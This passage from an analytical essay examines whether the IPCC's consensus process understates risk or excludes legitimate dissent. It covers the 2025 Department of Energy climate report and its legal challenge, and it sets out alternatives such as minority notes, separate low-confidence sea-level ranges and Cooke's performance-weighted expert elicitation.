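The dispute over emissions scenarios involves far more research, because many studies relied on RCP8.5, a scenario in which emissions keep growing strongly throughout the century. These studies often presented it as "business as usual". Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that the scenario would require a fivefold increase in coal use. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues answered that RCP8.5 had closely matched cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and remained useful for planning up to mid-century.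 In AR6, Working Group I noted that developments in the energy sector had made such high emissions less likely.

Climate projections have long tended to overestimate emissions. Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the earlier projections overestimated future carbon dioxide concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million. An assessment can therefore exaggerate how much warming to expect while understating what a given amount of warming will do to the ice sheets.

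### Cautious wording and missing worst cases

William Freudenburg and Violetta Muselli (2010) looked for caution in mainstream estimates by checking whether new findings were more often worse or better than expected. They reasoned that if the estimates were unbiased, the two would be about equally common. They chose US newspapers that earlier research had criticised for giving sceptics too much weight, and examined their reports of new climate science. Findings that things were worse than previously thought were more than 20 times as common as findings that they were better.

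The ratio is striking, but editors may prefer bad news even when they also quote sceptics. Counting articles also gives each finding equal weight, however small the revision. Nor does the ratio show that consensus was the cause, because if all the models left out the same process, new findings would tend to be worse than expected even if the authors were perfectly frank.

Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted the calibrated terms in Working Group I's AR5 report. The average confidence grade was "medium", and the average likelihood term was "likely" or its opposite, "unlikely". They called this tone remarkably conservative and traced it partly to the IPCC's own guidance. But "medium" is the right grade for a finding with middling evidence. Showing that the wording was too cautious would require checking how often the "likely" statements came true. If nearly all did, stronger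 words would have been justified.

The range that authors choose to print may also make projections more cautious. Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson, in *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios*, describe a 2020 paper in which past and present IPCC authors argued that sea-level rise was far more likely to exceed the projected range than to fall below it. Readers cannot see from a "likely" range how the remaining probability is divided between higher and lower outcomes.

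In a 2022 study, Florian Jehn and colleagues searched the IPCC's reports for mentions of particular amounts of warming and found that the focus had moved over time toward 2°C and below. The reports gave little space to warming of 3°C or more compared with its probability. Luke Kemp, one of Jehn's co-authors, took up the point with other colleagues in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They called for research on catastrophic outcomes and an IPCC special report on them, and blamed the neglect partly on a scientific culture of least drama and on the IPCC's consensus procedures.

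At least part of the shift has a simpler explanation. In 2015 governments adopted goals of 1.5°C and well below 2°C, and then asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C, so authors wrote about those temperatures. Lower expectations for emissions also justify giving extreme warming somewhat less attention, but not ignoring it, since a high climate sensitivity could produce severe warming from moderate emissions.

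### Models, emissions, authors or governments?

The studies that compare projections with later measurements differ in how far they can identify the source of an error.

| Study | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Hausfather and colleagues | Model physics from emissions | Authors' choices from governments' changes |
| Rahmstorf and colleagues | Sea-level modelling from emissions | Weak models from authors' reluctance to use other methods |
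| Stroeve and colleagues | Model results from authors' judgement | Weak models from natural variability |
| Garner and colleagues | The IPCC's ranges from those in the wider literature | Authors' caution from differences in how studies define a range |

Garner and her co-authors come closest to testing author consensus. They collected projections of global sea level at the end of the 21st century from 74 studies and compared them with the IPCC's.

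| IPCC report | IPCC range | Range of studies published since the previous report |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31 to 110 cm | −100 to 310 cm |
| 1996 | 13 to 94 cm | −26 to 113 cm |
| 2001 | 9 to 88 cm | 7 to 290 cm |
| AR4, 2007 | 18 to 59 cm | No new projections |
| AR5, 2013 | 26 to 82 cm | 17 to 205 cm, for models based on past observations |

The highest figure in the literature was above the IPCC's every time there were new studies. You would expect this if IPCC authors discarded the extremes, but also if you compared any summary with the single most extreme result. The ranges also measure different things. AR5 gives a "likely" range, which leaves out the tails, while many of the individual studies give a 95th percentile. An IPCC team that agreed completely with such a study would therefore still report a lower top figure.

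In their abstract, Garner and colleagues offer both the different definitions and a conservative tendency in consensus as possible explanations. In their summary for general readers, they mention only the conservative tendency, but their comparison cannot establish that it is the explanation.

Their history of the field gives a clearer example of authors using their judgement. AR5's authors knew about the models that project sea level from past observations, some of which gave a rise of around 2 m, and assigned them low confidence. They based their own range on models of the physical processes instead, which lowered its top end. AR5's total has matched the measurements so far, which counts in the authors' favour, although the two methods' projections differ most later in the century. AR4's authors had less to choose from, since nobody had published a new projection of global sea level between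 the 2001 report and theirs.

None of these comparisons tests the effect of government approval, because none checks both the authors' draft SPM and the approved version against what happened later. The low sea-level figures in AR4 came from the authors, not from delegates. Deletions like those in Berlin would not show up in any such check, because it can only assess figures that are still in the summary.

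## Does the search for consensus shut out legitimate dissent?

Some critics of the IPCC's consensus think it hides danger, while others believe the IPCC overstates how certain the science is, or how much harm warming will do. Still others accept its main findings but want readers to see where experts disagree, because they think democratic debate needs this or because they distrust unanimity as a sign of truth.

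### Does agreement breed overconfidence?

Curry's *No consensus on consensus*, a 2012 draft that preceded her published paper with the atmospheric scientist Peter Webster, uses a test from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Lehrer argued that agreement among experts gives outsiders a reason to believe something only if the experts were not trying to agree. Curry argues that the IPCC's consensus fails this test because the IPCC's rules oblige it to seek consensus. She adds that the IPCC's conclusions may still be right, but that the agreement is not evidence for them.

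She describes several ways in which a search for consensus could lead scientists astray:

- People find fallacies more easily in arguments for conclusions they reject, so a shared belief gets less scrutiny.
- As more colleagues endorse a claim, their endorsement makes up a growing share of the evidence each scientist weighs, and the measurements a shrinking share.
- The most confident members tend to sway a group. In experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat, when most people did not know the right answer, groups that followed the most confident did worse than their worst member.
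- Once the IPCC has claimed a consensus, its authors have a reason to ask whether a new statement would make that claim harder to defend.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they think independently. Suppose five researchers each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, both answers were equally plausible beforehand, and all five give the same answer. If they worked independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

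Lehrer's test is too strict. Any committee that signs a joint report has tried to agree, including committees that get things right. Most of the researchers whose work the IPCC assesses were not trying to agree, and many were competing. When thermometers on land, in the ocean and in boreholes all show warming, the matching results are evidence of warming even if the people summarising them wanted to agree.

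Most of Curry's support also comes from general psychology and philosophy. Her most direct evidence is a 2006 study in which Granger Morgan and colleagues questioned 24 leading atmospheric scientists about aerosols. Several gave much wider uncertainty ranges than the IPCC had published. This supports the charge of overconfidence but not the charge of exaggeration, because a range that is too narrow can leave out severe outcomes as well as mild ones. Curry accepts that the uncertainty includes both possibilities, and cites Oppenheimer's 2007 article in support of her argument.

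The two camps have since moved closer on procedure. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and their co-authors, who worry about understated danger, wrote that assessments should not aim for consensus, let alone enforce it. Curry's *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus* (2019) quoted the passage and in effect thanked them for opening "a welcome can of worms".

### Tol's withdrawal and the hearing dissenters get

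Richard Tol, an economist and coordinating lead author of an economics chapter in Working Group II's AR5 report, left the team drafting the Summary for Policymakers. His withdrawal made news when governments met in Yokohama in March 2014 to approve the summary. He said that an early draft had presented the risks of warming as manageable through adaptation and development, and that later drafts had replaced this message with an alarming list of impacts. He stayed on as an author of his chapter.

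The published SPM only partly supports Tol's complaint. One of its three main sections is about managing risks and building resilience, so the message had not disappeared. The SPM also gives a fairly low estimate of economic damage, a loss of 0.2 to 2% of income for about 2°C of additional warming, but it adds that losses are more likely than not to exceed this range. Tol objected to the emphasis, and comparing the SPM with the chapters cannot show which emphasis is correct.

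Defenders of the IPCC reply that its chapters do consider dissenting research. Critics cite a private email from 2004 in which Phil Jones, who co-led a chapter of AR4, wrote that he and his co-lead would keep two papers out of the report. In one of them, Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels argued that economic development around weather stations had inflated the measured warming. When the email became public in 2009, critics took it as proof that the IPCC suppressed dissent. But the review process had overridden Jones's stated wish. The final chapter discussed both papers, as an inquiry led by Muir Russell pointed out in 2010. Jones helped to write the chapter's assessment, which gave a reason for rejecting McKitrick and Michaels' conclusion. McKitrick disputed that reason.

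Giving a dissenting view a hearing doesn't require giving it equal space. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained that journalists "balanced" the conclusions of an assessment by hundreds of scientists with a few people who rejected them, which left the public confused about where most experts stood. A chapter that gave half its pages to a claim that had failed researchers' tests would mislead readers about the evidence. Curry points to a rival report by the Nongovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which listed over 30,000 scientists who do not support the IPCC's consensus. But a long list of names is a bandwagon appeal, which she also warns against in science.

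### The Department of Energy's report, 2025

In July 2025 the US government published its own dissent. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked the five authors: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five had questioned mainstream climate science or policy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), the White House had shortly before dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular review of the subject. Readers therefore had no new majority report to compare with the dissent.

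The Department of Energy's *Climate* page lists its main conclusions, which include the following:

- Warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good.
- US historical data do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense.
- US policy will have "undetectably small direct impacts" on the global climate, and any effects will emerge only after long delays.

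Some of this overlaps with the IPCC's findings. AR6 also reported low confidence in long-term trends in tropical cyclone frequency, although it found that heavy rain had become more frequent and intense over most land areas with good data. The claim about US policy may be right as arithmetic. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2026) later estimated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower the global temperature in 2100 by about 0.037°C. But the figure would be small for almost any single sector in a single country, so it can't settle whether each sector should cut its emissions.

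According to Curry (2025), the authors came together in April and had a short deadline, which E&E News' *Scientists slam inaccuracies in DOE climate change report* put at two months. Eight of the department's scientists and administrators reviewed the text, and the authors responded with "fairly minor changes". Some reviewers had been scathing. Waldman (2026), in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, reports that the comments, revealed in a court case, included the words "misleading" and "unjustified". The department then published the report, calling it a draft, and asked for public comment.

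| | IPCC working group report | Department of Energy report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the authors | The working group's bureau, largely from nominations | The Energy Secretary |
| Review before publication | Two rounds, open to outside experts | Eight department employees |
| Outsiders' comments | Considered before publication and published with replies | Invited after publication |

Curry writes that the report was not a "consensus seeking" document and that it describes areas of disagreement clearly, but also that each of its five authors approved it line by line. Readers therefore got another single collective voice, this time from people who leaned the same way. Nobody on the panel thought that the IPCC understates the danger, so the report could not show the full spread of expert opinion. In *A Red Team Climate Report*, Pielke agreed with Koonin that major assessments had excluded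 legitimate views, but he would have preferred one broad assessment that included them all to two competing ones.

More than 85 scientists answered the report with a 459-page document, over three times as long. They called the report biased, full of errors and unfit for guiding policy, and objected that Wright seemed to have recruited the group to promote a view his department already favoured. In September 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published an assessment of the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare. They concluded that the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding had been accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger. The EPA had cited the five authors' report in its proposal to repeal that finding, on which US limits for vehicle emissions depended. The Academies had not set out to review the report, but their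 conclusion contradicted the government's use of it.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under a law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and have a balanced membership. In September Judge William Young ruled that the law applied to the group but refused an injunction, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). The government later stopped contesting that it had broken the law's transparency rules. In January 2026 Young ruled that the Department of Energy had violated the law. Records showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times. His ruling addressed procedure, not whether the authors were right, and the department said it could keep the report online and keep using it.

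The records also cast doubt on the group's independence. Wright wrote in his foreword that he had "exerted no control" over the authors' conclusions, and the released emails do not directly contradict this. But the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes a department official who told the group in April that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. In another email, an official promised to pass on a new deadline from the EPA. The Fund was a plaintiff and chose which emails to quote. The EPA told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*), which could be literally true if the energy department relayed its messages.

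In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding on legal grounds. It said that, because of "concerns raised by some commenters", it was not relying on the report for any part of the decision.

### Critics who accept the findings

John Beatty and Alfred Moore, who write on science and democracy, argued in 2010 that whether outsiders should trust a conclusion experts agree on depends on the quality of the discussion behind it, and that unanimity is a poor guide to that quality. If a group insists on unanimity, members with doubts must keep quiet or leave, and outsiders can't tell whether the doubters were persuaded or just gave up. Hulme cites Beatty and Moore for the worry that requiring agreement produces premature agreement. Beatty and Moore propose that members jointly accept a position as the group's own while reporting that some of them still disagree. The public would then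 know that the majority had faced serious opposition and had not changed its mind.

The proposal works only if the opposition is serious. A government could appoint a panelist who would never change their mind, and that person's dissent would not be evidence of how good the discussion was. Beatty and Moore recognize this when they refer to a minority that the others cannot simply dismiss, but somebody still has to decide which minorities qualify.

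Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues (2010) object on democratic grounds. As Curry summarises their argument, the IPCC treats consensus as a stand-in for truth when the evidence is inconclusive, an approach they call "speaking consensus to power". This gives governments a clear basis for action, but it leaves policy vulnerable if the consensus is wrong and gives politicians less room to propose different responses. They want the IPCC to pay specific attention to people who think the problem is either more or less severe than the consensus view, for example in a chapter on dissent. They concede that too much emphasis on dissent could undermine the basis for any policy.

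Van der Sluijs and other colleagues had already argued in 1998 that the IPCC's long-standing range for climate sensitivity, 1.5–4.5°C, had "anchored" the policy debate. AR6 eventually narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, half as wide, by combining several lines of evidence. An anchored estimate may therefore be slow to change but still respond to evidence.

Hulme starts from an experiment on expert judgement in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data on football matches and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Hulme argues that if qualified people can reach different answers from the same data, disagreement doesn't show that someone has reasoned badly. He notes that many of the IPCC's fiercest critics share its belief that proper science ends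 in unanimity. They therefore treat a single dissenter as a refutation, and the IPCC makes their job easier when it advertises its unanimity.

Hulme also compares the IPCC to courts and parliaments, whose decisions carry authority without being unanimous. The comparison holds for public trust, which depends partly on fair procedure, but it works less well for the content of a finding. A majority of judges can settle a case because the law gives them that power, but a majority of glaciologists can't settle how fast ice will flow. His argument is stronger where the IPCC has to deal with values, such as how to price a human life, because no amount of evidence would make all reasonable people agree.

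In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely", meaning a probability of roughly two in three to nine in ten, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In *On the Value of “Consensus”*, Pielke (2006), who accepts the IPCC's consensus, asked whether someone who put the probability lower was a sceptic and someone who put it higher an alarmist. He had found that five IPCC contributors would give five different answers. He thought the full chapters contained nearly all legitimate views, so his criticism applies mainly to summaries and the people who quote them. Since 2010 the IPCC's guidance has asked authors to explain how they reached such judgements, but readers still can't see how individual authors differed.

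### What climate researchers think

A survey of a research consortium in northern Germany gives some idea of how widely researchers share these objections. In summer 2015, 138 of the consortium's 250 scientists answered questions about the IPCC. Half thought it appropriate for the IPCC to "speak with one voice" for climate science, 27% did not, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Support was strongest among traditional climate scientists and weakest among economists and social scientists.

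The respondents were much happier with the reports themselves. Of those asked about their own field, 83% thought the reports represented the state of knowledge well. Seventy-two per cent found the overall picture appropriate, 10% found it too alarmist and 7% too conservative. Only 7% thought the reports narrowed discussion in their field, while 61% thought they opened it up.

These answers count against the idea that the IPCC routinely shuts out the views of working scientists. They are weaker evidence about people at the margins of the field. The consortium was in one region of one country, and researchers who had left the field because they felt unwelcome would not have been members.

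### Informed dissent and manufactured doubt

Making more room for dissent also makes room for dissent that someone has paid for. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed how tobacco companies and others had financed doubt about scientific findings to delay regulation. An assessment that accepts every objection will include this material too. But requiring wide support first might have excluded the scientists who worried, before anyone had reported the ozone hole, that reactions on particle surfaces could destroy ozone.

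Judging dissenters by their politics does not work. Pielke compared James Hansen, who wrote that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3°C of warming with an uncertainty of at least 50%, to President George W. Bush, who said that nobody knew how much the climate would change. Pielke thought both statements were consistent with the IPCC, but only Bush's drew the charge of scepticism, because Bush opposed strong action. A reader replied that the public would hear "we do not know" as a denial of what scientists did know. But this objection was to what the statement conveyed, which is a better test than the speaker's politics.

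Philosophers have proposed criteria based on conduct instead. Helen Longino argues that a scientific community needs public places for criticism, shared standards for judging it, a willingness to change in response, and equal treatment of qualified people. Dissenters as well as the majority can fail to meet these requirements, for instance by repeating a claim without answering the objections to it. Hulme sets out Boaz Miller's three conditions for treating the majority's agreement as a sign of knowledge: the experts use common standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence converge, and the people who agree come from diverse backgrounds. The five authors Wright chose would struggle to meet the last condition, and the IPCC has trouble with the first because its authors come from disciplines with different standards.

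Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) tried to define dissent that damages science. They require all of the following:

1. Wrongly rejecting the mainstream finding would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks the field's accepted standards.
3. The dissenters guard against errors that would be costly to producers, such as unnecessary regulation, at the expense of errors that would harm the public.
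4. Those two kinds of cost fall largely on different people.

These conditions are hard to apply to the Department of Energy's report. Climate policy plainly meets the first and fourth, and the report's warnings about aggressive mitigation suggest the third. The dispute is over the second, since the 85 scientists say its authors broke those standards and the authors deny it. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann have argued more generally that no such criteria are reliable, and that trying to apply them can discourage legitimate critics.

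At the IPCC, the chapter team applies the criteria, and a dissenter may be attacking the team's own research, as Jones's email showed. Review Editors provide an outside check, but the authors still write the text.

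## How could an assessment report the range of expert views?

IPCC authors already have to describe valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus, but the team that rejected those views decides how much space to give them. Reformers have suggested letting dissenters write their own text, enforcing the existing rules more strictly, giving contested processes a separate projection, and questioning experts individually. Each would tell readers something different. For example, a signed note would explain a dissenter's reasons but wouldn't show how many colleagues agree, which would take a poll.

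### Signed notes by authors

Hulme wants the IPCC to help dissenting authors write minority reports, not merely allow such reports. He draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who thinks disagreement in science is unavoidable, and on Daniel Sarewitz, who argued in 2011 that science would be more useful to politics if experts set out "the broadest set of plausible interpretations" instead of forcing agreement. The political scientist David Guston proposed in 2006 that scientists on assessment panels vote, so the public could see how they divided.

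The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, has a milder version of this. When members of a working group interpret the evidence very differently, the report summarises the alternative interpretations, gives the scientific reasons for each and indicates how much support each had. Readers learn roughly how large the minority was without anyone having to sign a separate report.

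The main difficulty is deciding who may attach a note. The IPCC lets its 195 member governments record differing views, but Working Group I's AR6 report alone had 234 authors. If any author could add a note, a government that wanted to cast doubt on a finding could nominate someone willing to write one. Requiring five signatures would make notes harder to abuse, but a chapter may have only two or three ice-sheet specialists, and they may be the ones who disagree.

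Requiring published evidence would be a better test than counting signatures, although it would exclude ideas too new to have been peer reviewed. The Review Editors seem a better choice to apply this test than the chapter team, because the procedures that the IPCC (2012) was then revising bar Review Editors from writing the material they edit.

Notes would also miss milder disagreements. An author who puts a probability at 40% when the rest of the team says 25% probably won't write a note, and if several authors do the same, the chapter will make the team look more unanimous than it is.

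### Enforcing the rules that exist

After the error about Himalayan glaciers became public in 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, recommended that lead authors explicitly document that they had considered a range of scientific viewpoints and give a traceable account of how they reached their ratings of certainty. It said authors should assign probabilities only to well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and state whether each probability came from measurements, models or their own judgement. It also recommended formal expert elicitation for key results where practical, but it did not recommend minority reports.

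The IPCC's uncertainty guidance of the same year makes many of the same points. It also warns that estimates can stay anchored to earlier values for longer than the evidence justifies. It suggests that authors write down their private judgements before a discussion, to keep the group from converging too soon. Readers interested in disagreement would want to see these judgements, but the guidance doesn't recommend that teams publish them. A chapter could print them without names, next to the collective finding, with almost no extra work.

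A useful traceable account would list the studies behind a finding, show where they conflict, and explain why the authors gave some more weight. A specialist who disagreed could then find where their reasoning diverged from the team's. The procedures also encourage coordinating lead authors to hold wider meetings with contributors and reviewers on "areas of major differences", if time and money permit.

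These tools are attractive mainly because they need no new right for authors and no vote by governments, but they depend on each team's diligence. Guidance issued before AR6 asked authors to seek the "full range of views" but, according to Hulme, did not explain exactly what this meant or how to do it. People who reuse a chapter's numbers can also leave out the explanations that came with them.

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) shows how users misread AR5's sea-level projections. AR5 took the range that covered the middle 90% of its model results. It judged that the models missed some of the uncertainty, so it called this range "likely", meaning that it had about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. The paper examined five regional assessments that used these projections and had no IPCC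 author on the team. Four treated the range as having a 90% probability and one used the IPCC's standard definition of "likely", at least 66%, so none used the meaning AR5 intended.

AR5 also warned, in both the chapter and the SPM, that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a metre to the range. Four of the five regional assessments made some allowance for this, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as the reason. Most of the experts who wrote them apparently knew about the risk already.

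### A separate projection for contested processes

Several AR6 authors wanted the warning about ice sheets to be harder to miss. Kopp and colleagues, who have all worked on IPCC reports, explain the approach by distinguishing quantifiable uncertainty, which a single probability distribution can express, from ambiguity. Ambiguity arises when reasonable analysts look at the same facts and arrive at different distributions, or at none. The IPCC's first three assessments treated rapid ice loss from West Antarctica as improbable, when "ambiguous" would have described the state of knowledge better.

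AR6's sea-level authors produced several probability distributions for the rise by 2100, each based on a different way of estimating how the ice sheets will change. Two came from large comparisons of ice-sheet models. Another used a single model that includes marine ice cliff instability, a process in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the floating shelves in front of them are gone. The last used an expert elicitation.

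The authors judged that the two model comparisons agreed well enough to support medium confidence. They combined them by taking the lower of the two 17th percentiles and the higher of the two 83rd percentiles. If one set of models has 17th and 83rd percentiles of 0.5 m and 0.8 m, and the other has 0.6 m and 1.0 m, the combined range is 0.5 to 1.0 m. Under either set, there is at least a 66% chance that the true value lies in that range. The range is wider when the models disagree, so it shows readers some of the disagreement.

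For the other two distributions, the authors found limited evidence and low agreement. They added them to the first two to make a second, low-confidence range, and printed it in the chapter's main tables and figures beside the first. The results for very high emissions, measured from the average sea level of 1995–2014, were:

| | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-sheet evidence | Two model comparisons | The same two, plus the ice-cliff model and the expert elicitation |
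| Range for 2100 | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.63–1.60 m |
| Probability label | "Likely" | None |
| In the SPM | Solid line in a figure, with the range stated in the text | Dashed curve, and a sentence that a rise approaching 2 m "cannot be ruled out" |

The authors therefore agreed on a range for the processes they could project, and agreed that other processes might raise the sea well above it, without having to agree on how probable that was. AR4's range had left out faster ice flow. Its chapter gave an illustrative figure of up to 17 cm for this but did not include it in the totals, so planners who wanted a higher projection had to add it themselves, as some regional assessments did. Governments approved the sentence about 2 m along with the rest of AR6's summary, so line-by-line approval does not always keep a contested possibility out of an SPM.

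The separation also prevents some misleading averages. For 2300 under very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gives a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 m and the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 m. No method supports a midpoint between these ranges.

American states tried several versions of this idea between AR5 and AR6. California's 2017 assessment presented a high-end scenario of about 2.5 m by 2100, without a probability, alongside its probabilistic projections. New Jersey combined distributions much as AR6 later did. Maryland's authors drafted tables that gave the higher and lower projections equal prominence, then moved the higher one into the text because they feared readers would miss the difference in confidence. AR6's authors worried more that readers would overlook the high figures.

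Someone still has to decide which processes belong in which range, and a misleading label can undo much of the benefit. The SPM describes its dashed curve as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". AR6 defines low-likelihood outcomes as those whose probability is low or not well known, and Kopp and colleagues stress that the second meaning matters here. A reader who hasn't seen the definition will almost certainly assume the first. The method also doesn't show how many experts find the high figures plausible. AR6 had enough research to produce the low-confidence range only for low and very high emissions, and current policies would lead to emissions in between.

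Kopp and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether the approach works. They suggest checking whether future regional assessments interpret the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it.

### Asking experts one at a time

In an expert elicitation, each expert answers the same questions separately, usually by giving a range of values and a probability for that range, so the experts don't have to agree on wording.

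In an early climate example, published in 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists and asked each for a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, among other quantities. They printed the distributions side by side, so readers could see both the agreement and the outlier. Most centred on roughly 2 to 3°C, but one expert put the figure at about 0.3°C and was very sure of it. On quantities other than climate sensitivity, Morgan and Keith found more disagreement than consensus documents often conveyed.

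A chart of 16 distributions is an honest record but awkward to use, since an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs one set of numbers. Averaging the answers gives every expert the same influence, including any who are bad at judging probabilities. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method in the 1980s that tests the experts first. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis. It works like this:

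1. The organisers ask "seed" questions about quantities in the experts' own field whose true values they know or will be able to find out. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.
2. They compare the answers with the true values to get a calibration score. With 16 questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average have 0.8 true values below the 5th percentile, 7.2 between the 5th and the 50th, 7.2 between the 50th and the 95th, and 0.8 above. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a score near 1 is good and one near 0 is bad.
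3. They calculate an information score, which is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, set the weight to zero if calibration is below a cutoff, and scale the remaining weights so that they add up to one.
5. They use these weights to combine the experts' distributions for the quantities nobody knows yet.

In symbols, where C is calibration and I is information:

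weight ∝ C × I if C is at or above the cutoff, and 0 otherwise

An expert can't gain much by pretending to be certain, because narrow ranges raise the information score but lower calibration if the true values fall outside them. Calibration also varies far more between experts than information does, so it largely determines the weights. The cutoff is meant to encourage honesty, because when it is above zero, experts can expect the most weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't specify where to set the cutoff.

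### What the ice-sheet experts said

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) applied the method to Greenland and Antarctica in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. Cooke was one of the five authors. AR6 used this elicitation in its low-confidence range. Oppenheimer and Robert Kopp also worked on the elicitation, so support for elicitation and for AR6's approach comes partly from the same people.

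The team held two-day workshops in Washington and near London in early 2018. Twenty-two specialists took part, and nine others declined or couldn't attend. The experts discussed the questions as a group, then spent six to eight hours answering them privately. They estimated snowfall, melt runoff and the flow of ice into the sea for each of the three ice sheets, at warming of 2°C and 5°C. They also judged how far the processes were linked, for example how likely a very large loss in one place would be if another was losing a lot of ice. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. On the second day the organisers showed everyone the provisional results, and few experts changed their answers.

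The combined results for 2100, in centimetres above the level in 2000, were:

| | Median | 17th–83rd percentile | 5th–95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, 2°C of warming | 26 | 12–53 | 3–81 |
| Ice sheets, 5°C of warming | 51 | 22–112 | 7–178 |
| All sources, 2°C of warming | 69 | 49–98 | 36–126 |
| All sources, 5°C of warming | 111 | 79–174 | 62–238 |

The team calculated total sea-level rise by adding existing projections for expanding seawater, mountain glaciers and water stored on land to its ice-sheet estimates. With 5°C of warming, the 90% range for 2100 includes totals above 2 m. For the ice sheets alone, the top of the 17th–83rd percentile range was 94 cm after the team adjusted for differences in temperature, compared with 35 cm in AR5.

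The gap doesn't prove that AR5 was too cautious, because the experts answered about five years later, after new research on ice cliffs that other scientists have since disputed. An elicitation from 2012, before AR5 came out, is a fairer comparison in timing. For 3.5°C of warming, its median estimate of sea level rise from the ice sheets between 2010 and 2100 was 29 cm, and its 95th percentile was 84 cm. AR5's median for very high emissions was 19 cm, and its published range didn't include a 95th percentile. Experts' ranges widened further between 2012 and 2018, which Bamber and colleagues attribute mainly to researchers learning how complicated ice sheets are.

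The study also recorded why experts held their views. Eighteen of the 22 thought that ice loss from Greenland had recently sped up largely or entirely because of external causes such as human-made warming. On West Antarctica they split almost evenly, with seven favouring natural variability, seven favouring external causes and eight giving both equal weight. A chapter team could have written, correctly, that the causes there were uncertain, but readers would not have learned from this that the specialists were divided into three groups of similar size.

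### How the weights can remove a dissenter

Two experts had misunderstood part of the task, so the team left their answers out. Of the remaining 20, only eight reached the calibration cutoff of 0.01. According to the supplement by Bamber and colleagues, two of those eight together received 58% of the weight, and the other six received between 3% and 11% each. Using the cutoff with the best overall score would have kept only those two, so the team chose the lower cutoff to represent more experts.

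An invented example shows how much the weighting can matter. Three experts estimate the chance that the sea will rise by more than 2 m this century. The cutoff for calibration is 0.05.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 77% | 10% |
| B | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 23% | 30% |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 70% |

With equal weights, the answer is (10 + 30 + 70) ÷ 3, or about 37%. With Cooke's weights, it is 0.77 × 10 + 0.23 × 30, or about 15%. The cutoff excludes Expert C's estimate, but even without the cutoff, her low calibration would leave her with just 3% of the weight, and the answer would be about 16%.

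Cooke's weights may well give the better estimate. C gave narrow ranges for the seed questions and the true values often fell outside them, which is a good reason to doubt a figure as high as 70%. Bamber and colleagues report that performance weights do better than equal weights on accuracy and information when researchers test them on held-back seed questions. But the seed questions have known answers, and nobody has observed a large ice sheet collapse. C might be poor at stating percentiles and still understand ice cliffs better than A does.

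In the real study, changing the weights among the eight qualifying experts made little difference. For 5°C of warming, equal weights would have moved the median for 2100 from 43 to 46 cm and the 95th percentile from 170 to 179 cm, before the team added the ice loss already under way. But this doesn't show what the 12 experts below the cutoff would have added.

### Other limits of elicitation

Expert elicitation is least reliable on the questions where assessments most need it. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* argues that it requires suitable experts, sound procedures and known data for calibration, conditions that are hard to meet for poorly understood processes that nobody has observed. Experts are also often overconfident about numbers, as when physicists' early ranges for the speed of light and the mass of the electron proved too narrow.

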